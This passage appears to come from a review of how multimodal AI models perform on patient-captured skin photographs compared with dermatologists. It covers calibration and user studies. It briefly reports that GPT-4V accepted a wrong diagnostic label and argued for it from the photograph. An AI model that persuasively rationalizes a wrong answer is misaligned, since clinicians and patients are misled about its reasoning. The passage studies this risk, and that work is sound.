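Xu and colleagues ran the experiments between March and September 2024, and far better models have since replaced GPT-4V. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three recent low- to mid-priced models on photographs taken by patients. The models agreed with dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with one another, or slightly less well, depending on the measure. The models' confidence ratings were poorly calibrated, so a rating printed next to a written explanation would be an unreliable warning.

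Better diagnosis should leave fewer wrong labels to explain, but explanations of the remaining ones could still do harm. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that models did markedly worse on real consultations than on public benchmarks, mostly because they missed or misread visual features. They also relied too much on incomplete or misleading notes from the referring clinician. A model that relies on a misleading note might also accept a wrong label and justify it from the photograph, as GPT-4V did.

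Neither of these tests examined how the models' explanations affect users. The CORA study did test users, but with written exam questions instead of photographs. Its assistant used Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. The physicians saw passages from guidelines and a textbook, not reasons written by the model. A current model might describe a mole more accurately than GPT-4V, which could help people notice when the label doesn't fit, but it might also argue more persuasively for a wrong label.
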